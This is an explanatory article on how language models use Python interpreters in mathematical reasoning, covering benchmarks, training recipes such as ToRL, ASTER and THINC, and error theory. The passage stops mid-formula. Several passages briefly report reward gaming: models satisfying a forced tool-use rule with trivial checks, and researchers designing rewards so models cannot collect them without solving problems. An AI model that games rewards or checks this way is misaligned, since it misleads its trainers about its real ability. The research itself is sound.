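# Code Interpreters in Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models: How They Work and Whether They Replace Model Size

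## What it means for a language model to reason with a code interpreter

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. Given a mathematics problem, it writes out a solution in the same way until it reaches an answer. A code interpreter is a program that runs other programs, here nearly always short ones in Python. Since 2022, researchers have been combining the two. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes a program partway through a solution, the interpreter runs it, and the model continues writing with the output added to its text. In text-only reasoning, the model writes the whole solution without running any program.

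Giving a language model a code interpreter matters partly because of cost. Larger models, usually meaning those with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tend to solve more problems but cost more per token. Running a few lines of Python costs very little, so a small model with an interpreter might match a large one for less money. Several papers since 2022 have reported results of this kind. Whether a small model can do this depends on what the interpreter adds and which large model it has to match.

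### Why long calculations go wrong in text

A language model predicts the digits of a sum much as it predicts any other text, and each prediction has some chance of being wrong, whereas a processor adds with a circuit that gives the right answer every time. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several 2025 models to add pairs of random numbers from 1 to 100 digits long and write just the answer. Every model that worked without code lost accuracy as the numbers got longer. Most errors, including 87.9% of those made by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came from misaligning the two numbers or getting the carry wrong in a column that added up to exactly 9 or 10.

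Some of this comes from how models take in numbers. The software that prepares text for OpenAI's GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and GPT-5 did better in these tests when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Writing from left to right also makes addition harder. Ni (2026) points out in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that people add by hand from right to left because the carries travel that way, while a model commits to the leading digits first.

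Longer calculations are more likely to go wrong, though studies disagree about how accuracy falls with length. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors were roughly independent. If each borderline column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 50 such columns, that is about 61%. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran some 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, using models that could reason at length before answering, and found that a formula of this type fitted their data badly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up along the text and spoil the answer only once their total crosses a threshold, so accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops.

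Longer written working helps, at a price. Ni switched Google's Gemini 3 from its minimal to its high reasoning setting and saw accuracy on the longer numbers of one benchmark rise from 63.4% to 85.0%, for about 21 times as many tokens. (On shorter numbers accuracy fell, from 92.5% to 86.4%.)

The strongest models have also improved a great deal. On 31 October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems that involved adding numbers of up to 1,000 digits or multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly. Its three wrong answers were complete and in the same form as the correct ones, so a reader could not spot them without checking the arithmetic. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, answered 121 correctly, and in 93 of its 99 failures it ran out of its 32,768 tokens. Its 0.8-billion-parameter relative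 answered at most 23 correctly. At these lengths, at least, unreliable arithmetic is now mainly a problem for small models, so they have the most to gain from an interpreter.

A model can also reason correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, replaced one number in each of a set of grade-school word problems with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, worked through the problems in written steps, and its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%. When the researchers compared its solutions to the same question with small and with large numbers, the steps were nearly identical in 16 of 25 cases. In those cases the model failed at the calculation rather than the plan, which is a good reason to hand the calculation to something else.

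### The loop

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, which describes a system that learned to use an interpreter through reinforcement learning, give a compact notation for how the handing over works. Call the problem Q, the model M and the interpreter I. In round k the model writes some reasoning r and a block of code c, and the interpreter returns an output o:

(rₖ, cₖ) = M(Q ⊕ sₖ₋₁)
oₖ = I(cₖ)
sₖ = sₖ₋₁ ⊕ rₖ ⊕ cₖ ⊕ oₖ

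The sign ⊕ joins texts end to end, and s is all the text so far, starting out empty. The rounds repeat until the model writes a final answer. A trajectory is one complete attempt, including all its reasoning, code and output. A tool call is one block of code together with its output.

The model only produces text, and separate software runs its code. In ToRL, when the model writes the marker that opens an output block, the software pauses generation and runs the latest block of code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash can do no harm. It then pastes the result into the text, and generation resumes. The number of calls is usually limited. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) stopped after three rounds. ToRL allowed one call by default, after which the software ignored any further code and the model had to finish in text.

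The model doesn't have to write out its reasoning in every round. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, train models to write one short plan and then only code, with each block building on the output of earlier ones. In every version, the model must decide to call the interpreter and then copy the result correctly. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, its accuracy on long sums held up far better, and the remaining errors came from skipping the tool or miscopying the number.

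### A worked example

Take the problem of adding up all the whole numbers n from 1 to 100 for which n² + 1 is divisible by 17.

A text-only solution uses remainders. For n² + 1 to be a multiple of 17, n² must leave remainder 16 when divided by 17. This happens only when n leaves remainder 4, since 4² = 16, or remainder 13, since 13² = 169 = 9 × 17 + 16. The numbers with remainder 4 are 4, 21, 38, 55, 72 and 89, which add up to 279. Those with remainder 13 are 13, 30, 47, 64, 81 and 98, which add up to 333. The answer is 279 + 333 = 612.

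With an interpreter, r₁ might be a single sentence to the effect that a hundred cases are few enough to test one by one. Then comes c₁:

```python
total = 0
for n in range(1, 101):
    if (n**2 + 1) % 17 == 0:
        total += n
print(total)
```

The output o₁ is 612, and r₂ states the answer. Nobody had to think about remainders.

If the model leaves out the first line, the loop runs until n = 4 and stops there, because it cannot add 4 to a variable that does not exist. This time o₁ is an error message, "NameError: name 'total' is not defined". The message joins the text like any other output, so in r₂ the model can identify the missing starting value. Then c₂ is the program above, and o₂ is 612. The mistake adds one round. Li and colleagues return error messages on purpose, trimmed to the last line to save space. They show a real case in which a polynomial-evaluation program crashed with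 a TypeError, and the model then rewrote the function and got the right value.

Other mistakes produce no error message. In Python, `**` raises a number to a power, while `^` is a different operation on binary digits. If a model writes `(n^2 + 1) % 17`, the program still runs and prints 259. Only a check, such as trying n = 4 separately, would expose the mistake.

Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000,000 changes one number in the program. The program is still five lines long, runs in a fraction of a second and prints 58,823,470,588. A text solution that lists the qualifying numbers now has to write 117,647 of them. At two tokens for a six-digit number and one for the comma, that takes roughly 350,000 tokens, more than ten times what Mohsenvand's models had available. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) makes the general point that a loop takes a constant number of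 tokens in code, whereas text that goes through the same steps grows at least in proportion to their number.

That comparison holds for text that imitates the loop, but a good mathematician would use a shorter method. The numbers with remainder 4 are evenly spaced from 4 to 999,995, and there are 58,824 of them, so their sum is 58,824 × (4 + 999,995) / 2 = 29,411,970,588. The others run from 13 to 999,987 and sum to 58,823 × 500,000 = 29,411,500,000. The total agrees with the program's. A better idea can therefore replace the interpreter here, and a larger model may be more likely to find it. This isn't always possible. For example, nobody knows a comparable formula for how many n up to a million make n² + 1 prime, though the program that counts them is hardly any longer.

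### From one program to a trained habit

The early systems did not return the interpreter's output to the model. In 2022 Gao and colleagues prompted Codex to write one program per problem, which the interpreter ran once, at the end. Program of Thoughts, published by another group the same year, worked similarly. ToRA and MathCoder, both from 2023, put the output back into the solution so that the model could continue from it. Gou and colleagues built ToRA by training open models to imitate about 16,000 such solutions generated with OpenAI's GPT-4. A 7-billion-parameter ToRA model scored 44.6% on a set of competition problems when its training included written reasoning, compared with 36.8% without it. In 2025, ToRL and related work such as *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts when and how to call the interpreter.

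### Benchmarks, model sizes and budgets

Almost all the evidence consists of scores on fixed sets of problems with known answers. The ones that recur are these.

| Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic |
| GSM-Hard | GSM8K with one number per question swapped for an integer of up to seven digits |
| MATH, MATH500 | School competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other areas; MATH500 is a 500-problem selection |
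| AMC23 | Problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the stage before AIME |
| AIME | A US school competition of 15 problems with integer answers from 0 to 999; the two yearly papers make 30 problems |
| HMMT | Problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament for secondary-school students |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics |
| Omni-MATH-512 | The 512 hardest problems of a larger set that a program can grade reliably, as Lin and Xu selected them |
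| BeyondAIME | Contest problems harder than AIME |

AIME's 30 problems are a small sample, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Hwang and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.3% on AIME 2024, with a margin of 8.8 points either way. To reduce this noise, researchers have a model attempt each problem several times. A score marked avg@16 is the average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem. The pass@k measure is more generous because it is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. According to Ni, the strongest models score above 95% on GSM8K, so it no longer separates them, and AIME is close to being too easy as well.

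Many large models are mixtures of experts, networks that use only some of their weights for each token, so their size can be counted in two ways. The total parameter count includes all the weights, and the active count includes only those used for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones, which makes it about 59 times as large as a 4-billion-parameter model by the first count and 5.5 times as large by the second. The total is a guide to how much memory the model needs, and the active count is a better guide to the computation per token.

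The token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt, often about 32,000 in recent tests. Lin and Xu count the problem statement and the interpreter's output towards it. A tight budget gives code an advantage, for the reason the million-number example shows, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at a larger one.

### What counts as replacing size

In this literature, scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training, or the computing used to answer a question. In Hwang and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning raised one 4-billion-parameter model's average from 48.1% to 78.1% without adding parameters. For computing used while answering, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, distinguish sequential scaling, which makes a single attempt longer, from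 parallel scaling, which makes more attempts and then combines them or picks one.

Different kinds of scale, such as model size and the number of attempts per problem, can substitute for one another and for an interpreter. Gao and colleagues found that Codex, with one attempt per problem on GSM8K, solved 65.6% of problems when it reasoned in written steps and 72.0% when it wrote programs. With 40 attempts and a majority vote, it solved 78.0% and 80.4%. The interpreter's advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4 because the extra attempts had already caught many of the same mistakes. A fair comparison of model sizes therefore has to hold the other kinds of scale constant, or at least account for them.

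The claim that a small model with an interpreter replaces a larger model can mean two things. In the weak sense, the small model with an interpreter matches a larger model without one. For example, Hwang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model with an interpreter averaged 78.1% on five contest benchmarks, against 75.2% for Qwen3-235B-A22B working in text alone. In the strong sense, the small model matches a larger model that also has an interpreter.

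The million-number problem shows how much the two senses can differ. Any model that can write five lines of Python will beat a much larger one that tries to list 117,647 numbers, so the weak sense holds easily. If the larger model also has Python, it writes the same five lines and the models tie, but only because the program was so easy to think of. When the hard part is working out what to compute, an interpreter may help both models and still leave the larger one ahead. Anyone choosing between the models could give either one an interpreter, so the strong sense is the one that would justify buying the smaller model.

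## How models are trained to write and run code while reasoning

An interpreter does little for a small model that hasn't been trained to use one. Hwang and colleagues told their starting model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, to use Python, and it averaged 62.6% on their five contest benchmarks, a little below the 65.0% it scored when reasoning in text alone. After training, it averaged 78.1%. A comparison between a small model with an interpreter and a larger model therefore depends partly on how the small model was trained, and training recipes differ a good deal.

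Developers use two methods to train models to write and run code while reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on finished example solutions, which adjusts its parameters to make each next token of the example more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. Supervised fine-tuning can only teach habits that the examples contain, while reinforcement learning can also strengthen habits that nobody wrote down, provided the model already shows them occasionally. Most recent recipes use a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, called the cold start, followed by a long stage of reinforcement learning. ToRL is the easiest recipe to follow because it skips the cold start.

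### ToRL from problem to reward

Li and colleagues collected competition problems from three public sources. They removed proof problems and problems whose answers a program could not check reliably, which left 75,149. They then used LIMR, their method for selecting the problems most useful for reinforcement learning, to choose 28,740 that covered a balanced range of difficulty.

Earlier tool-using models such as ToRA had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn to use code without anything to imitate. They started with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which had learned to continue text but had no further training in following instructions or answering questions.

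The prompt is a few lines long. It sets up a conversation between a user and an assistant, with instructions to combine ordinary reasoning with programs and to put the final answer in a box, where the checking program can find it. It gives no guidance on when to write code or how much.

The model then starts an attempt, and the software runs its code along the way. Li and colleagues first tried a very fast Python executor, but it was not isolated from the training system, so a memory fault in one of the model's programs could have ruined the whole run. They switched to Sandbox Fusion, which is slightly slower but isolated. They also cap the number of tool calls at C, which is one by default, because the graphics processors sit idle while the sandbox works.

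At the end, a program compares the boxed answer with the known one. The reward is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. By default, the model gets no separate reward or penalty for its code.

Some of the finished text comes from the interpreter rather than the model. Li and colleagues mask those tokens, which means leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In the problem of adding up the numbers n for which n² + 1 is divisible by 17, for example, the model wrote a five-line program and the interpreter returned 612. Without masking, a successful attempt would train the model to expect "612" after that program, teaching it to guess outputs. A failed attempt would be worse, because training would make a correct output less probable. Li and colleagues report that masking made training much more stable.

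Masking seems to matter less in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate every example. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference between training with and without masking, and left the outputs unmasked. *From Collaboration to Capability* (2026) does mask them when training a compact model on solutions that the model worked out with help from larger expert models.

### How sixteen attempts become one update

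A correct answer to a problem that the model nearly always solves carries little information, while a correct answer to one that it nearly always fails carries a lot. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that takes this into account by having the model attempt each problem several times and scoring each attempt against the others. ToRL uses 16 attempts. The score is called the advantage:

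A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward of one attempt, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is (4 × 1 + 12 × (−1)) / 16 = −0.5. Each correct attempt lies 1.5 above the mean and each wrong one 0.5 below it, so the variance is (4 × 1.5² + 12 × 0.5²) / 16 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.866. A correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.5 / 0.866 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.5 / 0.866 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups gives these values.

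| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard problem. When all 16 attempts have the same result, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some recipes give a wrong answer 0 instead of −1. This doesn't change the numbers in the table, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

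Training problems have to suit the model. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 30,000 problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved steadily, but a 7-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family, a weaker starting point despite its size, got stuck with an average reward near zero. They then had the older model attempt every problem eight times, dropped those it always or never solved, and adjusted the rest to match the mix of difficulty the newer model had faced. After that, the older model improved too.

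The advantage then decides how the model changes. For each token the model wrote, let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. Training tries to raise the average over all these tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

The clip function holds ρ between two limits, which Hwang and colleagues set with ε_low = 0.20 and ε_high = 0.28. Raising the probability of a token in a correct attempt therefore improves the objective only until the probability is 28% higher than before. Lowering the probability of a token in a wrong attempt improves it only until the probability has fallen by 20%. The limits keep one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. Li and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the model being trained would explore more.

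Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes a sound step in a failed attempt less likely and a pointless tool call in a successful attempt more likely. On average, though, useful steps appear more often in successful attempts. That seems to have been enough to train ToRL. The share of its attempts containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and the 7-billion-parameter model later scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

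### More calls, and a penalty for broken code

Li and colleagues tested two changes to the default settings on their 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first raised C from one tool call to two. Average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose by about 2 points, and each training step took about a fifth longer. This gain is small. The model attempted each problem once, and one AIME problem moves the average by about 0.7 points, so three more correct AIME answers would have produced it.

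The second change subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any attempt containing code that would not run. Li and colleagues tried it because correct attempts had working code more often than wrong ones did, but it brought no improvement. They suspect that the penalty pushed the model towards very simple programs that were unlikely to crash but also unlikely to help. The correlation may also have been misleading, since harder problems probably lead to both more crashes and more wrong answers.

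*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) left out any reward for code that runs, so that the model would not find ways to collect it without solving problems. *THOR* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included one. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), THOR scores each step on whether its code ran and the whole attempt on whether the answer was right. ToRL's penalty for broken code applied to the entire attempt, including any good reasoning. The penalty's failure is evidence against penalizing the whole attempt, but weaker evidence against penalizing only the faulty step.

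### Learning from rewritten solutions

ReTool starts from text-only solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 removed the invalid ones. Feng and colleagues then prompted a language model to replace manual calculations in the rest with code and the code's output wherever this would help, and to keep everything else, including false starts. They checked the format, discarded solutions with wrong final answers, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the remainder for two epochs (passes through the data).

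Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards of +1 and −1 and with interpreter output masked, as in ToRL. The algorithm was PPO, an older method related to GRPO. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. On AIME 2024 the original model scored 26.7%, the cold-start model 40.9% with the interpreter, and the final model 67.0%. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, though the experiment doesn't show how much that stage would have improved the model without the cold start.

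Rewriting is limited because it keeps the original solution's method, as the n² + 1 problem shows. The text solution ends by adding up twelve numbers, so a model that rewrites it according to ReTool's prompt produces a program that adds twelve numbers. It would never produce the short loop that tests every n from 1 to 100, because whoever wrote the original had no interpreter to plan around.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on either ReTool's rewritten solutions or solutions that a model had produced from start to finish while using tools. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 4.4% after training on the rewritten solutions and 33.2% after training on the tool-use solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.8% and 17.9%. The two sets of examples came from different problems and different source models, so the rewriting may not account for the whole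 gap. The scores were also measured before any reinforcement learning, and such scores are a poor guide to how well a model performs after it.

### Filtering for code that does some work

*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the training behind the winning entry in an international contest for mathematical AI models. The researchers wanted examples that combined code with long reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the best open reasoning models of the time, did not produce them, whether the prompt contained instructions or worked examples. The researchers suggest that these models had been trained so heavily on text reasoning that they could hardly depart from their usual format.

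Researchers generated 1.2 million solutions with LIMO-Qwen-32B, a model that had trained on only a small number of reasoning examples and still followed instructions well. It used code on about half of the problems, but much of the code was irrelevant or only confirmed what the text had already worked out.

The researchers had another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, label each code block by whether it produced a new result or verified an old one, and by whether it was significant, moderate or trivial. A trivial block was one that a few steps of text could replace. They kept solutions that had at least one block that was both new and significant, or in which more than half of the blocks were new and moderate. They also removed solutions with wrong answers, no code, or more than two blocks. This left about 15,000 solutions, or one in 80.

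Fine-tuning on the 15,000 solutions was enough to change how QwQ-32B solved problems. It then wrote 700,000 new solutions, of which 260,000 had correct answers and used code. Filtering these for new and significant code made the results worse, so the researchers dropped that filter. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the 260,000 solutions and had it write more, and the final collection came to 1.7 million. The strict filter seems to have helped establish the use of code in the first batch but to have discarded useful solutions after that.

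The recipe also teaches a model to stay within a limit on tool calls. For each problem, the researchers stated a random limit from 1 to 8 in the prompt. After each program ran, the software added a note giving the number of runs left. The researchers discarded solutions that tried to exceed the limit. The trained model follows whatever limit the prompt gives, and in its reasoning it often mentions how many runs remain. In ToRL, by contrast, the software ignores any code past the limit. Moshkov and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Their models trained on 5.5 million examples, which also included text-only solutions and exercises in picking the best of several candidate solutions.

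In all of these recipes, the student inherits its teacher's habits, which are hard to infer from the teacher's accuracy. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares two possible teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. Both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, and their scores were within about a point on two harder benchmarks. But GPT-OSS-120B called the interpreter on 99.7% of problems, in code blocks averaging 137 tokens, while MiniMax-M2.7 called it on 66.4%, in blocks averaging 325 tokens.

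### Interaction collapse

Reinforcement learning can also undo a habit the model learned from examples. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called interaction collapse. During training, the model stops using the interpreter throughout a solution and goes back to reasoning at length in text, with one trivial check at the end. This is unsurprising because when the text reasoning is right, GRPO reinforces the whole solution, including the check.

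To see what prevents it, they took Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, varied only how it started, and ran reinforcement learning on each version.

| Start | What came before reinforcement learning | Tool use during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No examples | Drifted to a minimum |
| ZeroForceTool | No examples, but a correct answer earned a reward only if the attempt used a tool | Rose, then often shrank to shallow checks |
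| ReTool | The rewritten solutions of Feng and colleagues | Rose, then fell to a low level |
| DemyAgent | The tool-using solutions of Yu and colleagues | About four calls per attempt |
| ASTER | 45,000 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, all with correct answers and error-free code | Stayed high throughout |

The ASTER start also gave the highest accuracy. The ReTool and DemyAgent starts did no better than Zero, so a cold start does not always improve accuracy. In both the ReTool and DemyAgent sets, most solutions contain only one or two tool calls, and fewer than 2% contain more than ten. Requiring a tool call helps little, as the ZeroForceTool result shows, because a trivial call satisfies the rule.

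Zhang and colleagues then grouped their 45,000 solutions into subsets with at most one tool call (22,000 solutions), at most five (37,000) and at least nine (4,000). After reinforcement learning, the model that had started from the 4,000 solutions was the most accurate on AIME 2025, followed by those that had started from the full set, the at-most-five subset and the at-most-one subset. The amount of data cannot explain why the smallest subset gave the best result. Problem difficulty might explain part of it, since a problem that took the teacher nine calls is probably harder than one that took a single call.

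The researchers explain the result in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed highest in the model that started from the 4,000 solutions, which suggests that it kept trying different approaches for longer.

The same 4,000 solutions made the model worse at first. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored 72.7% in text before any of this training. With the interpreter, it scored 54.6% after the cold start and 85.0% after reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues' model also got worse before reinforcement learning. Someone who compares cold starts by testing the models right afterwards could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

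The number of calls allowed during reinforcement learning also mattered, and it had a larger effect than in ToRL's comparison of one call with two. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with a limit of 10 calls and another with a limit of 50, then tested both with limits from 2 to 256. When tested with a limit of 256, the model trained with the limit of 50 scored 83.0% and the other 77.7%. When tested with a limit of two, the model trained with the limit of 50 scored 32.3% and the other 51.5%. A model does best under a limit like the one it trained with, so a benchmark that allows few calls can underestimate a model trained to make many.

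Starting from scratch has other difficulties besides collapse. The interpreter inserts text to which the model assigns low probability, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the effect builds up over several calls and can make training diverge. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports that SimpleTIR, another system that begins with no examples, deals with this by discarding any attempt with a turn that contains neither code nor a final answer.

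### Leaving only the code

Hwang and colleagues went further than ASTER by changing the format of the solution. Their system, THINC, allows only code after the opening plan, so the model can't fall back on long text reasoning between programs.

Hwang and colleagues generated their examples with Qwen3.5-27B, showing it three worked solutions in the required format before each problem. They kept a solution only if the answer was correct, every block ran without error, there were at least three blocks, and the plan took up less than half of the tokens, which left 12,200 solutions. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with eight attempts per problem, in three stages. The first stage allowed 16,000 tokens and 20 tool calls. The second dropped the problems that the model now always solved. The third kept that filter and raised the limits to 32,000 tokens and 40 calls.

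None of the 12,200 fine-tuning examples contained a failed program. After fine-tuning alone, the 4-billion-parameter model still reached the right answer in 42.9% of the attempts whose first program crashed. Reinforcement learning raised this to about two thirds.

THINC and ASTER started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and went through similar reinforcement learning, so their results are comparable. THINC averaged 78.1% on the five benchmarks and ASTER 73.8%, with margins of error of 4.4 and 4.7 points, so the difference could be noise. They differed more clearly in tool calls, with THINC averaging 6.1 per attempt and ASTER 11.1. ASTER's subsets had suggested that more calls are better, but THINC did at least as well with about half as many. The number of calls may have mattered in ASTER's experiments mainly because solutions with many calls rely on code to solve the problem, which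 THINC's format requires from the start. However, the two systems learned from different teachers, which could explain some of the difference.

### Why a bonus for early code wrecked training

Lin and Xu noticed a habit much like interaction collapse in their own 8-billion-parameter model, which did most of its reasoning in text and called the interpreter late. They thought that earlier code would encourage the model to explore, and the direct way to get it was to pay for it. For each correct attempt containing code, they added a bonus to the reward of 1:

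R = 1 + δ × clip((p − mean(p)) / std(p), −c, c)

Here p is the position of the first code block, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the correct attempts in the same group that contain code. Because δ is negative, the reward is slightly higher when the first code block comes earlier than average and slightly lower when it comes later.

Training quickly collapsed because of how GRPO handles a group in which every attempt is correct. Suppose a group has eight correct attempts, four that start their code at token 1,000 and four at token 3,000. The mean position is 2,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000, so with δ = −0.1 the early attempts earn 1.1 and the late ones 0.9. The mean reward is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. With δ = −0.001, the rewards would be 1.001 and 0.999, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

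Normalisation removes the reward of 1 for a correct answer, since every attempt earned it, and scales the bonus up to the same size however small it was. The four correct solutions whose code came late therefore get an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer gets when half the group is wrong. As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so this happens more often in training.

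A bonus for tool calls doesn't always do this much damage. Yu and colleagues gave correct answers a reward of 1 plus 0.1 for each tool call, up to a cap, and normalised the rewards in the same way. When every answer in a group is correct, their advantages would also depend only on the number of calls, yet they trained a working 4-billion-parameter model. Lin and Xu's calculation explains how a bonus can dominate training, but the damage must also depend on other things, such as how often every answer in a group is correct.

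Their solution, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage after GRPO has calculated it:

A = A_correct + clip(δ × (p − mean(p)) / mean(L), −k × A_correct, k × A_correct)

A_correct is the ordinary advantage, based only on whether answers are right or wrong, and L is the length of an attempt. The adjustment applies only to correct attempts that contain code, and k is less than 1. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, so that A_correct is 1 for those four. Two of them start their code at token 2,000 and two at token 6,000, and their average length is 10,000 tokens. With δ = −2, the early attempts get 1.4 and the late ones 0.6. With k = 0.7, no correct attempt in this group could fall below 0.3, so all of them stay above the wrong ones, which are at −1. When the whole group is correct, A_correct is zero, so the adjustment is also zero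 and the group has no effect.

Training with ASPO was as stable as training without it. On AIME 2025, the model's first code block moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000, and the average number of code calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Lin and Xu read many of the solutions and found no meaningless code added early to collect the bonus.

Accuracy did not change. Lin and Xu present this as a success because the method altered the model's behaviour without making it less accurate. But they had also hoped that earlier code would lead the model to new strategies, and if it did, those strategies solved no more AIME problems than the old ones. Yu and colleagues found that fewer, more deliberate calls often gave better results, and THINC outperformed ASTER with about half as many calls. Together, these results make it doubtful that calling the interpreter earlier or more often helps much in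 itself.

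## What theory proves about adding an interpreter

An interpreter helps by reducing the number of steps that the model itself has to get right. If a model gets each written step of a calculation right with probability 0.99, and the steps succeed or fail independently, then it gets 100 steps all right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To get all 100 right nine times in ten, it would need an error rate of about one in a thousand steps. A program for the same calculation may be five lines long. If the model gets each line right with probability 0.99, the program is right with probability of about 0.95, and the interpreter then carries out the 100 steps without error.

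This calculation leaves out self-correction. If the model corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and its chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Mistakes may also not be independent, since a long solution may be harder to keep track of than a short one.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, do without the independence assumption. The chance of an error-free solution is the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on, however the errors are related. They assume that the error rate at step i, after a correct start, is ε₀ + γi/L, so that it grows with length. For m steps this gives

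P(no errors) ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

Guo and colleagues' constants for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, imply a per-step error rate of about 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. With these constants, the formula gives an accuracy of 77% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 34% at 30. On puzzles about rearranging a list, GPT-4o scored 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30. This match is only weak support for the formula, because Guo and colleagues estimated the constants from how accuracy falls with length.

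The bound covers only solutions with no errors, so a model that repairs its mistakes can exceed it. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy without tools fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps, and they attribute this to the models' architecture. Newer models make a fixed limit doubtful. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, solved nearly all of Mohsenvand's long-arithmetic problems.

Code might also help because it is a clearer notation than prose. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* by giving six models 1,113 algorithmic problems to attempt in three ways. Accuracy was 17.2% when the models reasoned in ordinary language, 17.4% when they wrote a Python program and worked out its output in text, and 48.8% when Python ran those same programs. The notation made no measurable difference, which fits the error calculation,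 since a model that works through a program in text still has to get every step right. In 1.6% of cases, working through the program in text gave the right answer and running it did not.

### What reinforcement learning can reach

Lin and Xu make the stronger claim that an interpreter lets a model produce solutions that training on text could never make possible. They start from a result about the limits of reinforcement learning in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). For a given problem, Wu and colleagues define a model's support as the set of correct solutions that it produces with probability above zero. They argue that reinforcement learning cannot enlarge this set, because the model learns only from its own attempts. A solution with probability zero never appears among those attempts, so no reward can raise its probability.

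Taken literally, this theorem is almost trivial. A language model's last layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text also has a probability above zero, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also has a gap. All of a model's solutions depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one solution changes the probability of others that the model never tried.

They therefore turn to the empirical support, the correct solutions with probability above a small threshold ε, such as 1 in 10,000. After one training update, they show, a solution that the starting model produced with probability at most τ has probability at most

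γ + (1 − γ) × e^β × (τ + √(2δ))

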